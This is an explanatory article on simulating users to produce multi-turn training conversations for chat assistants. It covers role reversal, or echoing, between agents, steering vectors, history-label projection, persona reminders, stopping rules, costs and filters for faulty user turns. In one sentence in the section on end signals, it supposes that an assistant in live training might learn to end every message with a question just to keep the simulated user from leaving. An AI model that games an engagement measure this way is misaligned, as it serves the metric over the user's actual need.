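There are vivid examples of the two agents copying each other, but little other evidence. At the end of one simulated hotel booking, the hotel's agent confirmed the reservation to "Mr. Smith", the name the customer's agent had given as its own. The customer's agent replied with nearly the same confirmation and said it looked forward to welcoming Mr. Smith to the hotel.

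### A direction for the user's role

Jeong and colleagues looked for the model's tendency to act as the assistant in its activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token, and it represents what the model has computed so far. Some concepts correspond to a consistent direction among these numbers, and adding more of it makes the concept stronger in the output. The team searched for a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's.

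They took 720 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 30 from each of 24 types. For each one, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, wrote a reflection from the user's perspective and another from the assistant's. GPT 5 Mini checked whether each reflection captured its role, and the team discarded the failures. They then recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection and averaged the differences:

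$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \big( h_\ell(d, \text{user}) - h_\ell(d, \text{assistant}) \big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of conversations, and $h_\ell(d, \text{user})$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the user's reflection on conversation $d$. The result is the user role vector. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction removes most of the topic-specific content.

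To steer the model, the team added this vector at one layer, for every token $t$:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha \,\lVert h_{\ell,t} \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the push is 30% as long as the activation itself. Anything stronger degraded the simulator.

The vector points away from most of the 20 assistant traits the team compared it with, most strongly from accommodating, rational and cooperative. But the similarities are modest, and they can't show that assistant training created the opposition without a comparison to the same model before that training.

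Steering had its clearest effect on style. The team gave the model 100 task goals and asked it to write a request to an assistant for each, without telling it to play a user. An LLM judge scored each message from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually it gave out information. At layer 11, the average rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 at $\alpha = 0.3$, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. For a goal about flat-pack furniture, the steered model asked for help in two short sentences. When steered the opposite way, it included most of the answer in its request, explaining how to check the parts, align the holes and tighten the fasteners.

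The evidence that steering makes disengagement more realistic is weak. In a test on 735 WildChat conversations of eight exchanges each, the model predicted after every reply whether the user would give up. Steering raised the share of conversations with a predicted departure from 48.4% to 66.8%. But the model picked the right exchange in only 4.4% of conversations, both without steering and at $\alpha = 0.3$, so on balance all the extra departures came at the wrong time. Choosing one of the eight exchanges at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Leaving more often does not make a simulated user more realistic if it leaves after the first reply, as the strongly steered one did in about 15% of conversations.

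### Too much of a user

Longer simulations revealed another drawback of strong steering. Qwen played a confused student in SimulatorArena's maths-tutoring task, and the team compared its messages with those of the people who had done it.

| Share of student messages with | Real people | No steering | $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
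| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

With steering, the simulated student misunderstood almost as often as people do, but it became far too doubtful and error-prone. Jeong and colleagues report an average exaggeration of 17.9 points, half of which comes from clarification questions. Even without steering, the model asked these twice as often as people did.

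Strong steering also reduced the differences between individuals. When the prompt described a particular person's writing style, the simulator's similarity to that person fell from 3.49 out of 5 without steering to 3.20 at $\alpha = 0.3$. With a profile of how the person interacts, it fell from 3.19 to 2.97, though it rose slightly under the weakest steering. One would expect this from a single vector averaged over hundreds of conversations, because it pushes every simulated user toward the same general idea of a user.

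A developer who can write a decent profile gains little from steering. Steering raised overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73 with a bare prompt, while adding reasoning, a profile and a target message length to the prompt raised it to 3.50. Changing the prompt this way also works on models whose weights the developer can't access.

The vector may be more useful as a measure. Across 3,150 unsteered conversations, activation along it correlated with similarity to real users at 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. In a separate test on 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, activation declined over the conversation with all four simulator prompts. The assistant's messages came from recorded conversations, so the assistant could not pick up the simulator's habits. The decline can therefore happen without the two copying each other, although the simulator may still have been copying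 the assistant.

This measure is hard to interpret, however. Prompts with detailed notes on a person's style produced a lower activation than prompts with only a goal, even though these profiles made the simulated student more realistic. A low value could therefore mean that the simulated user is drifting toward the assistant's role, or only that the prompt describes an individual in detail. Most of these results also come from one small model, and LLM judges did most of the scoring.

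### Echoing between two agents

Shekkizhar and colleagues measured role reversal, which they call echoing, on a larger scale. They paired 22 customer settings with three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. The four domains were hotel room sales, car sales, industrial supply sales and medical consultation. They used GPT-4o to classify whether either agent had taken on its partner's identity in each completed conversation.

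In the sales conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models. Gemini-2.5-Flash was consistently the worst, at 64% to 73%. Two Llama 3.1 models averaged 9.1% and 11.5%. These are also chat assistants, so if assistant training causes echoing, the details of that training must matter a lot. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The exact rates also depend on the judge. In one sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while three other judges found it in 38.3% to 46.2%. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations.

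Reasoning before each message helped only slightly. Echoing occurred in 32.8% of conversations for models that reasoned and 37.7% for those that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The reasoning traces rarely included a check on whether a message suited the model's role, and instead covered prices, amenities and keeping the conversation friendly.

The prompts ranged from one that only named the role to one that told the customer's agent that it represented the customer alone and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Stronger prompts helped some models, but Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed above 60% with every version.

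Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. (A turn is one agent's response, but the team doesn't state whether the count includes both agents' turns.) The team attributes the late start to the growing length of the conversation, but what agents say at the end of a sale may matter as much. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing usually began near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. In several of the published examples, the customer's agent goes wrong by confirming its own booking.

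The most effective remedy was a structured response, in which each agent had to write a short description of its own role and then, in a separate field, its message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% with the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The team left out the Gemini 2.5 models because they had trouble combining this format with tools, so the 9% excludes the model that echoed most and isn't comparable with the averages above. The method probably helps because the model describes its role just before it writes the message.

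These agents negotiate with each other, whereas a user asks for help. Each has private goals, its own tools and a score to maximise. The customer's agent also has an assistant's job, because its prompt tells it to book a room for a human. When it writes "I've saved that offer for you", it may be mistakenly sending the hotel's agent a report meant for its client. One Gemini model's reasoning mentions giving the details "back to the user", although only the hotel's agent would read them. Marta has no client, so this confusion should be rarer in her conversation.

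The medical consultations are closer to an ordinary request for help, and most models did not echo in them. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of them and the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the steadier models in the sales tasks, reached 30%, so a model that does well in one kind of conversation may not do well in another.

### Giving each model its own view of the history

The usual way to avoid contradictory labels is to swap them. Before each call to the model playing Marta, the simulated user, the program relabels her messages as "assistant" and the assistant's replies as "user", so the model continues its own side of the conversation. The swap is still awkward because it puts the assistant's advice where the model normally finds a request for help.

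Luo and Laban store each message under a neutral name instead, with $C$ for the client (their simulated user) and $R$ for the responder. Just before a model writes, the program converts these names into that model's point of view:

$$\phi_C(C) = \phi_R(R) = \text{SELF}, \qquad \phi_C(R) = \phi_R(C) = \text{PARTNER}$$

They call this egocentric context projection. As code, it takes a few lines.

```
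def view_for(me, history):
    view = []
    for speaker, text in history:
        label = "SELF" if speaker == me else "PARTNER"
        view.append((label, text))
    return view
```

One of their failed conversations shows the effect the labels can have. It opens with three messages, and the client has to write the fourth.

| Message | Stored as | Unswapped labels, both models | Usual swap, client's view | Projection, client's view | Projection, responder's view |
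|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the client wants to talk about | $R$ | assistant | user | PARTNER | SELF |
| Finds saving and investing confusing, and asks how to simplify it | $C$ | user | assistant | SELF | PARTNER |
| Suggests starting with goals and a monthly amount | $R$ | assistant | user | PARTNER | SELF |

The real conversation did not use the projection, and the client's next message was "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" This message is reasonable with unswapped labels, because the model reads the second row as a confused user's message and the third as its own advice, so it offers another suggestion. Ten messages later, the client was offering emotional support, and the responder thanked it. With the projection, the model would have read the confusion as its own and the advice as someone else's.

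Human annotators counted the conversations with echoing for nine pairs of models. The table gives the rates without the projection.

| Model playing the client | With GPT-4o-mini as responder | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the projection, the annotators found no echoing in any pair, and the rate for two copies of GPT-4o-mini fell from 82% to 0%. The projection also slowed persona drift, which Luo and Laban measured by asking the client the same questions about its values, coping and motivation throughout the conversation. The improvements were mostly small to moderate, and drift in DeepSeek's motivation did not change reliably.

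The LLM judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the projected conversations, depending on the pair, but the annotators rejected all of these flags. A developer who trusted the judge would have discarded nearly a quarter of the good conversations from one pair.

This is compatible with the judge's reported precision of 97.4% on conversations without the projection, although the two seem to conflict. The published agreement, precision and recall together imply that about 86% of that sample actually contained echoing, so the judge had few clean conversations to flag by mistake. It flagged roughly 15% of those, which is in line with its behaviour on the projected conversations.

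The main text describes annotators reading every projected conversation, but a caption describes them checking only the ones the judge had flagged. If the caption is correct, the zero leaves out any echoing the judge missed.

### Whether the projection beats an ordinary swap

A bigger doubt is whether the baseline already included the usual swap. For the client, the projection and the swap carry the same information, since renaming SELF to "assistant" and PARTNER to "user" makes their two columns in the table of labels identical. If the baseline did include the swap, the entire improvement must come from the names of the labels or from how the program presents them to the model.

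Luo and Laban call their baseline a "standard role-labeled dialogue prefix", which could mean a swapped history, but they explain the failures by referring to a shared transcript with absolute roles, which means no swap. In that case, the fall from 82% to 0% comes from fixing a mistake that careful developers don't make. They did not run the swap as a third condition, but someone else could, because their code is public.

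The swap probably isn't a complete solution either. Shekkizhar and colleagues print code that finds an agent's own last message by looking for the label "assistant". Their agents therefore seem to have had correctly swapped histories, but they still echoed. Contradictory labels can't be the only cause of role reversal, though negotiating agents may reverse roles for reasons specific to negotiation.

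The responder's instructions also limit the result. Luo and Laban told it to talk like a real person and a peer, to avoid structured advice and not to sound like an AI. Both models were playing ordinary people having a chat, and a client and a sympathetic peer are more alike than Marta and an assistant. Nobody would train an assistant on those replies, so the rates may not carry over to a pipeline that produces training data.

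*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) avoids the template's role labels by putting the whole history into a single message, with one party labelled HUMAN and the rest OTHER, and asking the model for the next message from HUMAN. As with NVIDIA's transcript prompts for Nemotron, the template then doesn't mark the user's words as an assistant's. The instructions also tell the model not to answer "as an assistant, analyst, or narrator".

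### Rules about what a user does

Most rules for keeping the model in its role are prohibitions. CAMEL's prompts contain "Never flip roles!", and the user prompt in *EmoLLM* (2026) tells the model that it is "NOT the assistant" and must not start solving the problem. Such rules don't specify what the simulated user should do instead.

*ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; a different Luo from the one behind SPASM) has a more positive rule. It is a pipeline that produces training conversations for agents that operate a computer. Under its "perspective lock", the simulated user provides information and does not request it. This is best read as meaning that the user supplies goals, facts and corrections, and never asks what the other party needs. It can't sensibly rule out all requests, because users make them all the time and another part of the same prompt requires "the single most useful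 next request". For example, Marta may ask how to sleep through the drilling, but not what the assistant would like to know.

The simulator must also follow three other rules. It has to write to suit the person's experience, so a senior engineer is brief and a junior one explains more. After an opening overview, it has to advance the task one step at a time. It also has to respond to what the agent actually did on the computer. In one of the published conversations, GitHub rejects the agent's credentials, and the user gives up on synchronising and decides to work with the local files. Without the third rule, a simulated user might assume that the step had succeeded and ask for a summary of files that were never downloaded.

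Luo and colleagues searched 202,997 user turns for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to", and found them in only 40 turns, or 0.02%. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the lock works, because they did not generate conversations without it, and the rate might have been just as low. The search also misses role reversals that don't use stock phrases, probably including the question about creating a budget. In their setting, only the agent can run commands, which also helps keep the roles distinct.

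Some simulators go further and don't let the model that writes the user's message decide what the user does next. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn agents, first has a language model read the assistant's reply and list what the assistant asked, satisfied or left out. The program then chooses the user's next action, such as accepting a suggestion, resisting it or withholding a fact, and a language model only writes the message. In the project's tests, simulators without this division could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time.

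For Marta, the program might choose "object that the room is already dark" before the model writes anything. The program can't choose to give advice because that isn't on its list of actions, although the model could still phrase the objection in an assistant's tone. The division also requires the program to keep private notes out of the conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) does this by storing the user's public messages separately from the simulator's private state.

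### When to repeat the persona

If a model follows its instructions less closely as the conversation grows, repeating them should help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to repeat instructions and what to repeat. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The team ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

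Without reminders, the symptoms faded quickly. The average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. The conversations with reminders started at nearly the same average score.

| What the program added | When | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
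| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about specific symptoms | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

The fixed schedule added a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24. The alternative checked the score every four messages and added a reminder only if the score had moved too far from its starting value. This gave no reliable advantage overall, and drift was so common that these conversations typically received four or five of the same reminders instead of three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short instruction to remember it.

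Each reminder wore off quickly, unsurprisingly, since the program showed it for a single reply and then removed it. In the fixed-schedule conversations, the score dropped by about five points over a stretch without a reminder and hardly changed over a stretch that began with one. Including the persona in every call is the obvious next step. Leins and colleagues didn't test that, but the decline was slightly smaller in separate runs with five fixed reminders instead of three.

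The 87% for specific instructions is probably too high, because the instructions were based on the same measure used to evaluate them. A monitoring model received the judges' current and target scores for all 18 symptoms, then instructed the student which ones to show more or less. The judges scored the next messages on those same symptoms. A monitor for Marta could still be useful if it detected, say, that her messages had become long and polite.

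None of this measures role reversal, because a simulated student can stop showing every symptom and still speak as a student talking to a friend. Personas and roles may both fade because the instructions become a smaller part of the context, but this is a guess.

The position of a reminder matters too. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried an "identity refresh" that attached the agent's instructions to the end of its own last message in the history. A customer's agent then copied the reminder, including its heading, into a message to the hotel, directly below a confirmation of its own booking. A model tends to imitate its earlier messages, including anything attached to them. Leins and colleagues avoided this by putting the reminder in a separate temporary message, which the program neither saved nor sent to the other model.

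### Putting the measures together for Marta

A developer could combine several of these measures in one call, which the program rebuilds before each of Marta's messages.

```
NOTES
<Marta's background notes, in full>

MARTA'S PART

Marta wants help with her own problem. She states facts about her situation, reacts to the last reply, and asks for what she needs. She isn't concerned with other people's problems or plans.

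CONVERSATION SO FAR
<every message, labelled MARTA or CHATBOT>

TASK
Fill in three fields.
  speaker:  who Marta is, in under ten words
  action:   answer, object, ask, accept or leave
  message:  only the words Marta types
```

Every call includes the full notes, so there is no reminder schedule to tune. The notes add only perhaps 150 tokens per call. The program saves only the message field, under Marta's name, and adds the user and assistant labels when it exports the finished conversation for training. The assistant receives the ordinary chat history without the notes.

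This combination is a reasonable design, but no published test covers it. A sensible test would compare it with the usual label swap, using the same model, intents and opening requests for both. A few hundred conversations of each would be enough. People should read a sample from both without knowing which is which, because an automated judge that wrongly flags one clean conversation in seven could easily hide the difference.

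## Limiting the length and ending the conversation

Marta's prompt lists "leave" among the actions she can take, but Naous and colleagues' ending test showed that a prompted user seldom leaves. The two models keep talking after the assistant has solved the problem, often by thanking each other. Li and colleagues warn that such a conversation might run to thousands of calls and cost hundreds of dollars before it outgrows the model's context. Extra messages also give the models more chances to swap roles, which tends to happen late in a conversation.

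*Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) reports similar trouble in debates between people and language-model agents. The agents didn't end conversations correctly on their own, so the researchers gave them a message budget. Pairs of people most often stopped after about ten messages, though some debates ran longer, while pairs of agents most often stopped in the range of the budget. A developer who sets a limit may therefore also be setting the typical length.

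### What a long conversation costs

Suppose a conversation has $N$ messages of $m$ tokens each. The model that writes message $k$ first reads the $k-1$ messages before it, so the total history read is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} m(k-1) = \frac{mN(N-1)}{2}.$$

With 200 tokens per message, this comes to 9,000 tokens for 10 messages and 156,000 for 40. The conversation is four times as long, but the models read about 17 times as much. (Each call also includes a prompt, which adds a fixed amount per message.)

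Caching reduces the bill. If a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the software can reuse its computation for those tokens. Each model then processes at most two new messages per call, its own previous message and the reply to it. That makes $m(2N-3)$ new tokens over the whole conversation. The other tokens are cached, and commercial services usually charge less for them. The last column below assumes a tenth of the normal price.

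| Messages | Tokens written | History read | New tokens in the history | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 3,400 | 3,960 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 38,000 | 7,400 | 10,460 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 156,000 | 15,400 | 29,460 |

Even with caching, the cost of reading rises more than sevenfold between 10 and 40 messages. The savings also depend on the prompt's layout. Marta's notes come before the conversation and never change, so the software can reuse them along with the earlier messages. A reminder at the top that changed with every call would prevent this reuse.

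### A fixed or randomly drawn length

The simplest method is to give every conversation the same number of exchanges. NVIDIA used three. This makes the cost predictable and avoids having to judge whether the user is satisfied. But the nurse's conversation needed only two exchanges, so a third would force the model to invent another question. A conversation about a harder problem might end before the problem is solved.

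Drawing each conversation's length from real logs gives a more natural spread. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that 27.7% of conversations in one collection of shared ChatGPT conversations ended after one exchange and over 65.5% within five. But a length drawn this way still doesn't depend on what happens in the conversation. Marta might get two exchanges for a complicated problem and eight for a simple one, whereas a real person decides whether to continue based partly on the last reply.

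A developer can use the drawn number as a maximum and let the simulated user leave earlier. The conversations will then be somewhat shorter on average than the real ones, because they can end before the maximum but not continue past it.

### An end signal from the simulated user

Only the simulated user is given the intent, so it is best able to judge when to stop. The prompt that Suh and colleagues used tells it to give a fixed signal once the goal is met or the assistant can't help any further. Without the second condition, the simulated user would have no instruction for ending a conversation in which the assistant can't meet the goal.

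*τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, has three signals for ending a conversation: the customer has what they wanted, the agent has transferred them, or the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. Separate signals let the program distinguish a satisfied customer from a gap in the instructions.

The signal to end the conversation can still come late. In one of the benchmark's sample conversations, a customer with no phone service will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. After reseating the SIM card, the customer reports full signal strength and thanks the agent. The agent replies with good wishes, and the customer thanks the agent again before ending the conversation. If a developer trained on this conversation, the last assistant turn would be a courtesy.

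A conversation can also end too early, for example when the user supplies a missing detail and leaves before the assistant can use it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, forbids the simulated caller to hang up in the same turn that it gives information or approval. The caller may hang up after five turns without progress. It must also say goodbye before hanging up, which suits a phone call but would add more pleasantries to a written dataset.

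*MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for map assistants, simulates a less patient user, who can leave after two turns without new information. A reply such as "Hold on" ends the conversation and counts as a failure. These rules are sensible for catching empty promises, but the user also leaves if a reply only states facts and contains no guiding question. The first reply the nurse received was a list of tips, so under this rule she could have left before mentioning the drilling. In live training, an assistant might learn to end every message with a question just to keep the user from leaving.

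The program also has to recognise the signal reliably. AutoGen, Microsoft's library for conversations between agents, can stop when a chosen word appears in a message, so the word should be one that nobody would use in ordinary conversation. Marta's structured response avoids this problem because the program can read "leave" in the action field and discard the message field.

### CAMEL's five stopping conditions

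CAMEL combines an end signal with four rules that the program enforces. The last column suggests what to cut before training.

| Condition | What has probably happened | What to cut |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives no instruction for three rounds | The models are exchanging thanks or have drifted | Those three rounds |
| The assistant gives the user an instruction | The roles have reversed | That reply and the user turn before it |
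| The user writes the end-of-task word | The user considers the task complete | The word and any reply to it |
| Either party reaches the model's token limit | The conversation no longer fits | An incomplete last reply and the user turn before it |
| The conversation reaches 40 messages | No other rule stopped it in time | Nothing, unless the ending has become repetitive |

The first condition allows an occasional faulty message, but it also lets three bad rounds into the transcript. The second is stricter and ends the conversation after a single instruction from the assistant. Even conversations that finish with the end-of-task word need some cleaning up, since the programmer in the trading example replies to it by offering to help with other tasks.

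Li and colleagues also counted the reasons their conversations ended. In AI Society, the most common reason was that the assistant gave an instruction, so role reversal ended more conversations than the user deciding that the task was complete. In the programming dataset, the most common reason was the token limit, because replies containing code are long.

Few conversations in either dataset reached 40 messages, which the team takes as evidence that the limit is reasonable. But the other rules may have ended the conversations before they reached it. The gpt-3.5-turbo of early 2023 had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, so 40 messages would fit only if they averaged no more than about 100 tokens each.

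The team then removed the "Solution:" and "Next request." format from the assistant's prompt. More conversations ended with the end-of-task word, and fewer ended because the assistant gave an instruction. "Next request." probably makes it harder to finish, since it is a request for more work even when none remains. But without the format, the assistant also made more empty promises. Giving both models a list of subtasks in advance had the same effects.

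### SPASM's termination detector

Luo and Laban leave the decision to a separate model, which runs at a lower temperature than the two speakers to make its judgments more consistent. Their pseudocode for the process is:

1. The client writes a message, and the responder answers it.
2. The program sends the last few messages to the detector.
3. The detector checks whether the client's last message shows closure, for example with "that helps" or "that's all". The message must not contain a question, and the recent messages must not introduce a new concern.
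4. The detector returns a yes or no with a one-sentence reason.
5. If the answer is yes, the conversation ends. Otherwise, the models continue, up to 25 messages each.

The paper's description differs slightly in that the checks begin only after a set number of turns. Waiting is probably safer, since people also say thanks in the middle of a conversation. The detector reads only a few messages each time, so the total amount of text it reads grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square.

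The main weakness is that the client has to signal the ending in words. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot, and 11.5% of those on the Flourish app. Most people simply left, although farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the most engaged ones. A tired nurse on her phone might well leave without saying goodbye too. In SPASM, a blunt client who never acknowledges an answer could continue to the limit, so the longest conversations may come disproportionately from the least polite personas.

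The timing also causes a problem for training data. The detector runs after the responder has replied, so a conversation that ends this way includes a reply to the client's closing remark. Checking the client's message before asking for a reply would avoid this and save a call.

### Comparing the limits

The stated limits are hard to compare because the developers count messages differently. CAMEL's limit of 40 covers both parties' messages together, while SPASM's limit of 25 applies to each party separately, so SPASM allows more messages in total. The reading estimates below again assume 200 tokens per message and no caching.

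| Source | Limit as stated | Exchanges | Messages | History read, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Three turns | 3 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Suh and colleagues | Length of five | 5 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Li and colleagues (CAMEL) | 40 messages | 20 | 40 | 156,000 |
| Luo and Laban (SPASM) | 25 turns per agent | 25 | 50 | 245,000 |

NVIDIA's figure is the planned length of every dialogue, while the others are maximums.

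The five-exchange limit has the clearest basis in real use, because it covers 91% of WildChat conversations. But it covers a smaller share of the multi-turn conversations that a multi-turn dataset is meant to imitate. More than 60% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange, so if both figures describe the same conversations, at least 22% of the longer ones go beyond five exchanges.

Suh and colleagues point out that a short limit gives a simulated user's errors less time to accumulate, but also gives the assistant less chance to learn strategies that help later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. They suggest starting from part of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This would provide examples of later exchanges without requiring the simulated user to write everything before them.

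For ordinary chat, five exchanges is a sensible starting point. Work with software agents needs more, since real multi-turn sessions in PersonaForge's sample had a median of ten user messages. Limiting the length of each message also helps control costs. Suh and colleagues allow 1,024 tokens for the user and 2,048 for the assistant, so five exchanges can contain at most 15,360 tokens.

### What to store

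The training copy of a conversation should end on a useful assistant turn, so the program can remove any user turn after the last reply. If the conversation ends with "thanks, will try that" and "You're welcome!", the program should remove both messages. This matters most when a developer trains on only the final reply, because the example would otherwise teach the model only to say "You're welcome!" The assistant needs to know how to answer thanks, but a few deliberately chosen examples can teach that.

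The program should keep the removed messages in a separate field, since they may show whether the user was satisfied. It should also record why the conversation stopped. The current CAMEL-AI library makes this easy by reporting a termination reason for each party. For the nurse, the record might look like this:

```
exchanges_kept:  2
stop_reason:     user_satisfied
removed_ending:  "thanks, will try that" / "You're welcome!"

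other stop reasons:
  user_gave_up, no_progress, role_reversal,
  missing_information, token_limit, length_limit
```

A conversation that stopped at the length limit may contain only good replies, even if the problem remains unsolved. One that stopped because the user gave up probably ends with a bad reply, which the developer should remove or replace. If 80% of the conversations in a trial batch stopped at the length limit, the developer should read some of the endings before paying for the full dataset, because the simulated user may be unable to end a conversation.

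## Finding and removing conversations with mixed-up roles

A stop reason of "role_reversal" marks only the conversations in which the program detected the problem as it happened. Other conversations with mixed-up roles look normal because their labels alternate, the template accepts them, and every message is fluent. To find them, a person or a program has to read the user turns and decide whether a user would have written them.

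Even a few bad turns make this worthwhile. If each user turn has a probability $p$ of being faulty, the chance that a conversation of $n$ exchanges contains at least one faulty turn is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 8$, this is $1 - 0.98^8 = 0.149$, so a 2% fault rate spoils about 15% of the conversations.

| Exchanges | 1% of user turns faulty | 2% faulty | 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
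| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

Faults are not quite independent, although the formula assumes they are. One reversal makes the next more likely, so faulty turns cluster in the same conversations, and the table overestimates how many conversations they spoil.

### Seven faults in user turns

Two papers print real examples. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, searched CAMEL's conversations for reversed roles. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, generated conversations to train a more empathetic assistant and listed what went wrong in the user turns. The table uses one example from each paper and marks the others as invented. The last column gives invented examples of genuine messages that would fail the same test.

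| Fault | Example | First test | Genuine message that could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of help | "Can I help you with something else" (Shayegani and colleagues) | A list of service phrases | "let me know if you need the full error log" |
| Answering one's own question | The user asks for three guest speakers, gets them, and presents the same three as its own solution (Das and colleagues) | Long runs of words shared with the last reply | A user who quotes a sentence from the reply to question it |
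| Second-person prompt | "You are a nurse who wants to sleep better." (invented) | Runs of words shared with the simulator's prompt | An order number that has to be exact |
| Leaked template tokens | A complaint about the drilling, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn (invented) | Exact search for the model's special tokens | A programmer who asks what one of those tokens does |
| Both parties in one message | A complaint about the drilling, then advice on earplugs under the label "Assistant" (invented) | A role name followed by a colon | Someone who pastes in an old chat and asks about it |
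| Mention of being an AI | "As an AI, I don't sleep, but many nurses use earplugs." (invented) | Phrases such as "as an AI" | "why does it keep saying 'as an AI' in my essay" |
| Needless thanks | "Thank you so much, that was really helpful!" (invented) | Nothing remains after removing the thanks | The same message from a polite person |

Needless thanks are the mildest of these, and a developer can delete them along with the reply, as Ding and colleagues did. Offers of help and self-answered questions do the most damage, because the assistant has to respond as if it were the user. They are also the hardest to find with a word search.

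### Second-person prompts in published work

The message that Shayegani and colleagues found is a second-person prompt that asks the kind of question an assistant would ask. *ToolSandbox* also includes an example in which the simulated user misunderstood its task and "became an assistant instead".

Documented cases of a simulated user repeating its own instructions are much harder to find, but many developers have written rules against it. The simulator prompt in *ReIn* (2026), which comes from τ-bench, forbids repeating "the exact instruction". *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tells the simulated user not to refer to its instructions. The prompt in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) forbids the simulator to describe the user or mention that it is following a description. One of Wang and colleagues' judging prompts penalises leaked control labels. These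 rules suggest that the problem occurs, but developers also copy each other's prompts, so the rules are weaker evidence than a few printed examples would be.

The test for this fault is fairly reliable because the developer has the simulator's prompt on file. A program can flag any user turn that shares, say, six consecutive words with the prompt. It should skip strings that the user has to reproduce exactly, such as an error message. Copied text is even easier to find in Marta's case because the notes are stiffly worded, and a tired nurse wouldn't type "declines all sedatives".

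Searching for messages that begin with "You are" works less well, because real users often open with a line like "You are a strict English teacher" to tell the assistant what part to play.

### Why a search for "you" fails

After reading a dozen reversed messages, a developer may notice that most address the other party as "you" and decide to search for that word. Here is how that search would perform on six invented user turns.

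| User turn | Contains "you" | Who gets the help | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can you make it shorter" | Yes | The user | No |
| "you missed the part about the drilling" | Yes | The user | No |
| "You are a strict English teacher. Correct my essay." | Yes | The user | No |
| "You are a nurse who wants to sleep better." | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| "Would you like me to draw up a sleep schedule?" | Yes | The assistant | Yes |
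| "Earplugs or a fan can help with the noise." | No | The assistant | Yes |

The search flags five messages, three of them good, and misses the advice about earplugs. It would also remove many of the conversations in which the user objects to a reply. Lv and colleagues included "you missed" in their list of expressions for finding corrections in real sessions. Simulated users are already too agreeable, so it is especially important for developers to keep conversations with objections.

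The test is whose problem the message is about. Users often give instructions, and "put it in a table and check the totals" is normal because the user wants the table. The message about earplugs is faulty because it is written as if the assistant were the one who can't sleep. A word search can't distinguish the two, and even a language model needs the earlier messages to do so.

### Searching CAMEL for its own markers

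CAMEL's "Instruction:" and "Solution:" labels make conversations with mixed-up roles easier to find. Das and colleagues counted a user turn as in role if it contained "Instruction:" and as reversed if it contained only "Solution:". For assistant turns, they swapped the two labels. They counted a message with both labels as in role and a message with neither as an interruption. Interruptions were often irrelevant apologies or empty praise.

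They found role reversals in 2.94% of conversations and interruptions in 26.12%. Among the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also contained a reversal. If these percentages cover all 25,000 conversations in AI Society, the counts are roughly as follows.

| | Conversations | With a role reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one interruption | 6,530 | 537 | 8.2% |
| No interruption | 18,470 | 198 | 1.1% |
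| All | 25,000 | 735 | 2.9% |

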